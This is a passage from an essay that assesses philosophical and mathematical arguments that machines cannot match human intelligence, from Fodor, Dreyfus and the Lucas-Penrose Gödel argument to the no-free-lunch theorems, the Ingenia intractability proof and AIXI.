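Lake and colleagues thought the neural networks of 2016 lacked important ingredients, but they presented these as a list of things to build. The first is what they call developmental "start-up software", the knowledge children have very early. It includes intuitive physics, such as expecting solid objects not to pass through each other, and intuitive psychology, such as expecting people to have goals. The next ingredients are about learning. People build causal models of how things work, combine old concepts into new ones (compositionality), and get better at learning from one task to the next. The last ingredient is a way to use these models quickly.

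Lake and colleagues attribute one component ability, learning a new task from little experience, to people's strong inductive biases. These are preferences for some patterns over others that let a learner generalize from limited data. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether people are born with these biases or acquire them.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the example of Frostbite, an Atari video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a neural network that learned by trial and error, practised for about 924 hours of game time and still scored less than 10% of what a professional player achieved after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was barely better than random play after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched about two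 minutes of expert play on YouTube, then matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People could also take on new goals immediately, such as beating a friend by only a few points, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

Another example is people's ability to learn an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. After training on five alphabets, the best neural networks made errors on 23% of new characters, while people made errors on 4%. But a program that represented characters as sequences of pen strokes matched people after the same amount of training. So a program had already automated this narrow ability, although neural networks had not.

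Lake and colleagues wrote that building the ingredients from scratch by gradually adjusting the connections of a fixed network "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". This is a guarded claim about current methods, and they suggested ways around the problem, such as building in more structure or having programs search for better network designs.

Later systems have closed part of the gap. In 2021 Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. With two hours of play per game, it beat the average human score across 26 Atari games, although it remained far below the human score on Frostbite. People can also give language models new goals in words, without retraining them. The evidence on intuitive psychology is mixed. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites two studies from 2024. In one, GPT-4 models matched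 or beat people on most tests of reasoning about other minds. In the other, performance fell sharply when researchers changed the wording.

### Fodor on thinking that draws on everything

Fodor helped found the theory that the mind is a computer, and later argued that the theory fails for the most important kind of thinking. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he divided the mind into input systems, such as vision, and central systems, which form beliefs and make decisions. He held that input systems are informationally encapsulated, meaning they cannot use what the central systems know (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*). This is why two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

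Central systems have no such restriction. They rely heavily on abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet street usually concludes that it has rained, but not if the sky has been clear all day and it is Tuesday, when the street cleaners come. Almost any belief could matter, and which explanation is best also depends on how simply each one fits with everything else the person believes.

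In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that computation cannot do this. His target was the classical theory, on which thinking means manipulating sentence-like representations according to their form. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct the argument in detail. In a shorter version it runs:

1. How people form beliefs and plans depends partly on how much a new belief would simplify or complicate the rest.
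2. On the classical theory, a mental process responds only to the form of a representation, which is the same wherever the representation occurs.
3. So on the classical theory, adding a given belief must always simplify or complicate things by the same amount.
4. But the amount varies. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins a plan to sail to Chicago and makes no difference to a plan to drive there.
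5. So the classical theory can't explain how people form beliefs and plans.

Ludwig and Schneider reject step 3. A representation can contribute the same form to every plan and still have different effects, because its effect also depends on the rest of the plan. Adding a gram of mass to the Moon barely changes its size, but adding a gram to a star on the verge of collapse could change its size enormously. They make the same point with shapes built from squares, treating a shape with fewer sides as simpler. Filling in the corner of an L-shape made of three squares turns it into a larger square, which reduces the number of sides from six to four. Adding a fifth square brings the number back up to six.

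This reply seems to show that the argument fails as a proof. Ludwig and Schneider do not claim to have shown that the classical theory is true. They find it implausible that thinking depends on features of beliefs that change with context, but they say this is an empirical question.

Even a sound version of Fodor's argument would not apply to many machines. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker objects that Fodor attacks the claim that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine (Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer), whereas his own claim is that the mind is a computational system. Fodor also considered and rejected a version of the theory in which a representation's form can depend on its surroundings. Ludwig and Schneider explain one problem with that version, which is that psychologists want to say that the same belief can figure in different plans, and they can't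 if it becomes a different belief in each plan. But this is a requirement on a psychological theory, and an engineer whose program plans trips well doesn't need to identify the same belief in two plans.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that repeatedly recalculates the numbers representing each word based on other words in the text. The numbers for "no wind tomorrow" can therefore differ between a sailing plan and a driving plan. An ordinary computer does this through simple arithmetic, so purely local steps can produce behaviour that depends on context. This doesn't show that these models weigh evidence as well as people do, but Fodor's argument gives no reason to think they can't.

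### The frame problem

Fodor's worry is related to an older puzzle in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot's knowledge consists of logical statements, including one that painting a block changes its colour. The robot can't deduce from this that painting leaves the block's position unchanged, so the programmer has to add that as another statement. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that nothing changes unless something changes it, and they mostly regard this technical problem as solved.

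Philosophers use the same name for a broader problem, also known as the relevance problem, which is to explain how people find the relevant beliefs without checking all of them. For example, a person who hears that a bridge has closed quickly realizes that it affects the drive to work but not the price of eggs. Checking every belief on its own might be feasible, but beliefs can matter in combination, and just 50 beliefs have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. The paper *Yes, it does* separates this problem from Fodor's argument about simplicity, as do Ludwig and Schneider, and refuting that argument doesn't solve the relevance problem.

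Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, describes Fodor as raising problems of principle about a tension between local computation and global thinking. The relevance problem instead lets sceptics argue that finding what matters would take an impractical amount of computation, an argument supported by researchers' failure to solve the problem. But only an exhaustive search has to consider every combination. A brain has limited cells and energy, so people must have some faster way to find what matters.

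People also overlook relevant facts, and scientists can take decades to notice that a result in one field bears on another. A machine only has to do as well as people, so it matters how thorough everyday thinking is. Fodor compared everyday thinking to scientific inference, and philosophers still argue about the comparison. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends a modified version of the comparison against Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels, who had denied that it was useful. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke argues that even a mind made entirely of specialized modules could carry out abduction.

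Language models don't search through their knowledge one fact at a time. The amount of computation they need to process a word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how many facts they learned in training. The models still overlook relevant facts and get distracted by irrelevant ones, but their performance is hard to reconcile with the claim that a computer must either check every fact it knows or fail.

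### Dreyfus on skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI for half a century, beginning with a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. According to Alpcan and colleagues, his main point was that human intelligence does not rest on symbols, an idea he took from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. He singled out one component, skilled coping, which means acting well in familiar situations without reasoning about what to do. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts stop. For example, an experienced driver just sees when to slow down.

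According to Dreyfus, this depends on background understanding, such as knowing what a queue is for or how close to stand to a stranger. People acquire it by having a body and growing up among other people. He thought nobody could write it all down, because every rule needs further rules about when to apply it. A machine that works only from explicit facts and rules would therefore never have enough of them.

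Dreyfus's conclusion follows only for machines that work from explicit facts and rules, as most AI programs did in 1972, when he published *What Computers Can't Do*. He did not rule out an artificial organism made of parts sufficiently like those of a human being.

Dreyfus's predictions have a mixed record. In 1965 he mocked the weakness of chess programs, and two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the time. Deep Blue's later victory raised a more serious difficulty. The machine won by search, with nothing like the intuition Dreyfus found in human experts, so chess at the highest level turned out not to require skilled coping.

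His doubts about hand-written rules held up much better. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as a huge collection of logical statements. After decades it had not given a machine human common sense, and most of the field had turned to systems that learn. Alpcan and colleagues note that symbolic researchers were hostile to Dreyfus, while connectionists received him more positively.

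Networks that learn don't need explicit rules, so Dreyfus needed a different premise to cast doubt on them. In 1988 he and Stuart Dreyfus suggested that a network might have to share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalize the way people do. He later added that it might also need a humanlike body with human needs. This is a much stronger claim, and language models are evidence against it, at least for tasks done in words. They have no body, yet they can explain what a queue is for and advise someone who has jumped one by mistake.

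The claim is harder to dismiss for physical skills. *What General Intelligence Requires* discusses OpenVLA and pi-0, two robot-control systems trained on recorded robot movements, images and instructions. The paper accepts that this is real training in physical action, but objects that the systems first acquired their concepts from text and web images. A child learns in the opposite order. However, whether a robot can clear a table as well as a person depends on its performance at the task, not on the order in which it learned.

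### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave another argument for a barrier in a 2022 paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Their argument rests on affordances, which are the things an object or situation allows an agent to do. An engine block is part of a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and his colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance and that no procedure can deduce new uses from old ones. An algorithm, they say, is confined to possibilities its designers defined beforehand. They conclude that organisms, which can discover new affordances, have an ability that no algorithm can have.

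They mean "cannot" in close to the strongest sense, because they locate the limit in the nature of algorithms. Their argument depends mostly on the premise that fixing a machine's basic operations also fixes the uses it can find. They also appeal to how living things maintain themselves, which connects their view to a separate argument about whether anyone can model a complex system at all.

This premise is doubtful. The 26 letters of the alphabet can form about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters, and writers keep finding new things to say with the same letters. Similarly, a designer can fix a robot's basic movements without knowing every use the robot will find for a brick. People don't have a complete list of uses either. They work out a new use when they need one, and a machine could do the same by generating candidates and testing them in a model of the world or by trying them out.

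Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that the machine must still recognize that a candidate is useful, and that usefulness depends on having goals of one's own. Organisms have such goals because they must keep themselves alive. But a claim about performance doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so if someone tells a machine to open a coconut, all that matters is whether it succeeds.

Psychologists test the verbal part of this ability by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average than people's, though the best human answers matched or beat them. The result is limited, because the chatbots had probably been trained on many similar lists, and suggesting a use is easier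 than carrying it out. It still counts against the view that algorithms can produce only the uses their designers listed, since nobody gave the chatbots a list of uses.

### Constraints on general intelligence

*What General Intelligence Requires*, a paper from July 2026, proposes 23 properties that it calls structural constraints on general intelligence. They come from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and each must have support from at least two independent traditions. The paper examines six of them in depth.

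| Constraint | What the paper finds missing in present systems | Its view of the stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Words tied to the things they stand for | Whether training on more than text could fix this is contested |
| Causal reasoning | Reliable answers about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise | Neural networks may be able to acquire it |
| Embodiment | Concepts built up from bodily experience | That general intelligence needs a body goes beyond the evidence |
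| Cultural transmission | Taking part in passing on knowledge, beyond learning from the results | That taking part is necessary is hard to establish |
| Institutional intelligence | Taking part in rule-governed institutions | It is unresolved whether a system without this is insufficient or only incomplete |
| Incentive compatibility | Acting effectively among agents with private information and conflicting interests | The gap was large in early 2026 |

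In all six cases, the paper gives evidence that present systems lack something, but doesn't show that machines can't have it. It states that it "does not argue that AGI is impossible". It also attaches similar reservations to many of the other 17 constraints. For example, it leaves open whether the lack of continuous self-correction is a structural limitation or an engineering problem.

Causal reasoning comes closest to presenting a mathematical barrier to automation. The paper relies on the work of Judea Pearl, who distinguishes questions about what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. Answers to the first kind don't settle the others without further assumptions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, and nobody could learn this from records of barometers and storms alone.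 People face the same limit and get around it by experimenting and by using what they already know about causes. Machines can also run experiments, and a computer can follow Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions, given enough causal assumptions.

The paper argues that these constraints are irreducible and infers that no single advance can satisfy them all. It bases the irreducibility claim on Fodor's 1974 argument that many different physical arrangements can realize the same higher-level property. Money, for instance, can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer. If this also holds for the properties that intelligence requires, it is a reason to think that something other than a brain could have them.

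Irreducibility also doesn't imply that the properties must improve separately. Height and vocabulary are different, but both increase as a child grows. The paper predicts that progress on grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning, and says a correlation above 0.7 between tests of the two, across at least ten families of leading models, would be evidence against this. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's study was slightly above 0.7. They used different tests and compared individual models instead of families, so their result doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes strong correlations between different abilities less surprising.

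To show that progress can fail to carry over, the paper cites two sets of visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first, ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, but the best entry in a 2025 competition on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, reached only about 24%. That entry was a specialized system. By December 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 had narrowed the gap, scoring above 50% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

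Some of the constraints also mix ability with legal status. The paper says that a system whose words have no tie to physical reality cannot be a witness or a party to a contract. Courts may well refuse to let a machine testify, but that is a decision about its legal status, and the machine could still describe an accident accurately.

### From "unexplained" to "impossible"

Sceptics who appeal to mechanistic theories often conclude that an ability cannot be automated because a theory does not explain it. In 1983 Fodor half-jokingly proposed a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Even if he was right, the law describes the state of psychology. It implies a barrier to automation only if we also assume that nobody can build what nobody can explain. But farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood genes, and Nguyen observed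 that modern AI has advanced in much the same way.

Objections to one theory of how thinking works also don't necessarily apply to the others. Classical symbol processing may be a poor explanation of how people judge what is relevant, and Dreyfus was probably right that hand-written rules would never capture common sense, but neither point rules out a machine that works differently.

Optimists can make a similar mistake. A theory that an ability is a form of computation doesn't supply the program or show how long it will take to find one. Newell and Simon made this point about chess, where a player can easily recognize checkmate without knowing how to reach it.

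## How to check a mathematical proof that machines cannot be intelligent

Some sceptics rely on mathematics instead of a theory of how people think. They offer a proof that no machine can match human intelligence, or that nobody can build one that does. A sound proof would be the best possible support for the claim that a mental ability cannot be automated, but it establishes only its own theorem. The sceptic still has to show that the theorem is about a mental ability.

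An example from geometry shows how much depends on the exact wording. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Those tools can still trisect a right angle, and an ancient method that historians credit to Archimedes trisects any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it.

Even a reader who can't follow every line of a proof can ask:

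1. What exactly does the theorem state, and what does it assume?
2. Does the mathematical object in the theorem match the ability that the barrier claim names?
3. Would the same reasoning also prove something that we know is false?
4. Would people be subject to the same limit?

The last question matters because a limit that people share can't stop a machine from matching them.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

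The best-known proof of this kind starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer program to check any proof. A system is consistent if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it. According to a slightly stronger version of the theorem, which another logician proved later, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some arithmetical statement that can be neither proved nor disproved in it.

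For any such system S, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G. If S proved G, then S could also prove that this proof exists, which would disprove G. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

Lucas relied on this theorem in 1961 to argue that the human mind is not a machine, and Penrose did the same in books from 1989 and 1994. Their versions differ in detail, but the core is:

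1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as a human mathematician.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. S is consistent, so it doesn't prove its own statement G, although G is true.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition.

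Gödel's theorem supports only part of this. It implies that if S is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement just as a mathematician can. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. Because S is supposed to have the same powers as the mathematician, this means knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument.

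People have a poor record of judging whether a system of reasoning is free of contradictions. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, mentions that Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research. He also explains that even one contradiction in a formal system makes every statement provable, including 0 = 1, which leaves no unprovable truths for the argument to rely on. According to Charlesworth, applying Gödel's theorem to people requires assuming that they are infallible and that they reason only by formal rules, and experiments in cognitive science contradict both assumptions.

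Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, more like a machine malfunctioning than following its rules. People who notice a contradiction retract a claim, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove every statement. But engineers can also build a machine that makes guesses and retracts them. Its answers at any moment needn't be the theorems of one consistent system, so the argument can't assume that every machine is equivalent to such a system. Lucas and Penrose could instead say that they mean an ideal mathematician who has corrected every mistake, but general intelligence doesn't require anyone to be an ideal mathematician.

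Turing already considered an objection of this type in 1950. He answered that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to take much satisfaction in a machine's failure. He added that a person can outdo one machine without outdoing all machines at once.

Turing's last point also shows why the argument needs the premise about consistency. Suppose we argued only that the mathematician is not a machine because she can prove a truth that machine M can't. A second machine with all of M's axioms plus M's statement G can also prove a truth that M can't, so by the same reasoning it would not be a machine. To avoid this, Lucas needs the mathematician to see that every consistent machine's G is true, including the G of a machine as powerful as she is, and that again requires her to know that her own reasoning is consistent.

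People have a similar limit. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so it seems true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers.

Several logicians and philosophers have tried to work out what the argument does establish. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that it shows, at most, that if people are machines, they can't know which machines they are. Gödel had concluded in a 1951 lecture that either no machine can match the human mind or there are mathematical questions that people can never settle. He preferred the first option but didn't claim to have proved it. Charlesworth derives a similar result without assuming that people are infallible: either cognition isn't computation or it has a blind spot about itself.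 Penrose's 1994 book gives another argument, meant to avoid the earlier objections. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that its premise, that we know our own reasoning is sound, leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

The Lucas-Penrose argument also concerns a very unusual ability, which is to recognize the truth of a statement about a formal system that captures all of one's own mathematical powers. No job or examination requires this, and a machine that failed at it could still do every task that people actually do. Penrose would answer that seeing the truth of G reveals a process that people also use for ordinary understanding. That hypothesis about the brain would need evidence from physics or biology.

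### No free lunch

Sceptics also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The theorems imply that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no method of learning from examples does better on average than any other.

A small case shows why. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that take three bits as input and give one bit as output, because each of the 8 inputs, from 000 to 111, can have the output 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees the correct output for six inputs. The outputs for 000, 001, 010 and 011 are 0, and the outputs for 100 and 101 are 1. The learner must guess the outputs for 110 and 111.

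So far the output has always been the same as the first bit. One learner expects this to continue and guesses 1 for both remaining inputs. Another expects the pattern to break and guesses 0 for both. Four of the 256 functions fit the six examples:

| Output for 110 | Output for 111 | Correct guesses if the learner continues the pattern | Correct guesses if the learner breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
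| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both learners average one correct guess out of two, the same as tossing a coin. The four functions split evenly on each unseen input, so the six examples don't help predict the other two outputs.

This result depends on treating the four functions as equally likely. Suppose instead that the last function, in which the pattern continues, occurs 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The learner who continues the pattern now averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 correct guesses out of two, or 80%, while the learner who breaks it gets 20%.

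Expecting the first-bit rule to continue is an inductive bias, and the theorem shows that learning requires a bias that suits the world. Pentera, in a blog series on machine learning, says the word "uniform" makes the theorem misleading, because most possible functions have no structure to learn. We can check this by counting. With 10 input bits there are 1,024 possible inputs, so writing out all of a function's outputs takes 1,024 bits. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,004 bits. So fewer than one function in a million has a description even 21 bits shorter than the full list of outputs, and a function drawn uniformly would almost certainly look like noise.

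People would do no better than machines in such a world. *The Relativity of AGI* uses the theorem to argue that no system can be good at learning in general, regardless of which tasks it faces. This seems right, but it is equally true of people, and the barrier claim is about tasks that people can learn. A sceptic would have to show that no machine can have a suitable inductive bias for those tasks. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, which are also common in real-world data. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even before any training.

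### The Ingenia theorem

The most ambitious recent proof is also about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they prove that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to use examples of what people do to build a human-like AI. Her job is easier than a real engineer's because she has as many error-free examples as she wants and can use any method that anyone ever invents. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

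They call her problem AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair of situation and behaviour comes up. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

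Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if people might show 2 of 8 possible behaviours in each situation, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would need to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

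To prove that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, along with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which makes it as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems, even though the two cases are so far apart.

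The proof connects the two problems as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that comes out on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
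5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

The argument relies on a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP, the claim that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has proved either, and Charlesworth notes that experts consider P versus NP the leading open question in computer science. But nearly all of them expect P ≠ NP to be true, so the lack of a proof isn't a good reason to reject the result.

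Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. They also extend the result from general intelligence to individual abilities, including language, problem-solving, reasoning, analogizing and perception. If they are right, they have found a mathematical barrier to automating several of the abilities that make up intelligence.

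They give two arguments for this extension. One is that each of these abilities is itself open-ended, so the theorem applies to it directly. The other is that if engineers could quickly build each part of the mind and quickly combine the parts, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this argument shows only that either building the parts or combining them must be intractable. Each ability could still be easy to automate if combining them is intractable.

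### What is wrong with the Ingenia theorem

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy argues that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program could generate examples. The appendix to the proof explicitly requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

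The difference matters when the proof applies Dr. Ingenia's method to the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples are unrelated to human behaviour, as van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on them completely. If so, it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

Human behaviour is highly structured, so a model of how people play chess can use the rules of chess, and a model of how they respond to what they see can use regularities in natural images. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this, at least roughly, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

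He also shows that the same proof would establish something false. Only the names of its variables tie it to human cognition. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", it becomes a proof that no machine can feasibly learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. But neural networks have sorted them successfully since 2012, and the first to do so were of a type whose inductive bias suits natural images. The proof would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

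A hard problem can have easy cases, so a defender of the proof could say that ImageNet was solved despite being intractable. Guerzhoy mentions this as a remote possibility, but it can't explain the bright and dark pictures. Even if it could, it wouldn't help the sceptic, because engineers could then build AGI even if that is intractable too.

The underlying mistake is to assume that a particular case is as hard as the worst case. For example, one well-known problem is to choose true or false for each of many variables so that a list of conditions holds. No known method solves every case of this problem quickly, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show whether a particular case is hard, just as Wantzel's theorem doesn't rule out trisecting a right angle.

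Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Guerzhoy answers that some of these conditions, such as perfect data, make her problem easier than the real one, but requiring her method to cope with any distribution makes it harder. Unless they can show that this requirement adds no difficulty, they don't have a lower bound.

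Guerzhoy considers several ways to repair the proof. He says van Rooij has suggested it is significant that the distributions aren't completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate examples from them. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction rules out very little, since it allows even text that breaks every rule of grammar. A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

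Another way to repair the proof is to appeal to people's ability to carry out algorithms. People can encode a message by following the steps of a secure code, but no machine could feasibly learn to predict the coded message from the original alone. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and learning may become much easier if the training examples include their written steps. If the examples leave out the steps or a secret key, the task becomes impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person couldn't do it either. If the algorithm is already known, a machine can simply run it.

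Children are a good test of whether people would be subject to the same limit. Within a couple of decades, a child learns how the people around it talk and behave, from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia has. A defender of the theorem could answer that evolution has given children suitable inductive biases. But then such biases are enough to make the problem manageable, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine couldn't have them.

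The theorem also doesn't support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even the very low standard in the definition of AI-by-Learning. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly supplied the last word of 76% of the passages in a test called LAMBADA, where a random guess from the dictionary would almost never be right. This result doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about how quickly the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that machines must do badly at any particular level of complexity, including the level people deal with.

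Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone can build AGI by learning from data. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right inductive biases. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. In part of their paper, they argue that people who call AGI inevitable need a method that provably works in a realistic amount of time. That demand is reasonable for someone who says success is certain, but too strict for someone who only expects progress to continue.

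### A formal measure of intelligence

Mathematicians have also tried to define intelligence directly. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. An environment here is any situation in which the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Their measure, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

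where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6. An agent with expected rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.125, which is also 0.6. The two agents do well in different environments but count as equally intelligent.

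Legg and Hutter avoid the no-free-lunch theorem by weighting environments unequally, so some agents can do better than others overall. The weights favor simple environments, which builds an inductive bias into the definition.

Hutter had earlier described an ideal agent, called AIXI, that chooses the best possible action by this standard. At step k, in a task that ends at step m, it takes the action

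aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program q that would produce the whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to the actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. So AIXI considers every program that could be generating its experience and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan, takes the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and repeats the process.

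For instance, suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. If a reward of 1 is behind the left door according to the shorter program and behind the right door according to the longer one, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI opens the left door.

No computer can run AIXI. To do so, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs fit its experience, but some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The complexity K is uncomputable for a similar reason. A sceptic could therefore correctly say that perfect intelligence, in this sense, is mathematically impossible for a machine.

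AIXI's uncomputability doesn't show that a machine can't be as intelligent as a person, because people don't consider every possible program before acting either. An uncomputable ideal can still have useful approximations. Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but it is too slow to be practical, since the time it needs for each decision doubles with every bit added to the maximum program length. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much more practical approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. These are modest achievements, but they didn't require computing AIXI exactly.

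The measure also has no terms for component abilities such as memory, reasoning or imagination. It counts only the rewards an agent obtains, so two agents can reach the same score in completely different ways. The theory therefore can't imply that any particular component is impossible to automate, or even that intelligence has components.

Even as a measure of overall intelligence, Υ has a serious problem, because it depends on the lengths of programs, which vary with the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave terribly, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Anyone claiming that machines must score lower than people on Υ would therefore need to specify a language and justify the choice.

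### Proofs that nobody can recognize AGI

*The Relativity of AGI*, from January 2026, contains a proof about recognizing AGI rather than building it. The paper defines an AGI as an agent that meets conditions such as doing well on most tasks and transferring skills from one task to another. It claims that no computer program can read an agent's description and correctly tell, in every case, whether the agent is an AGI.

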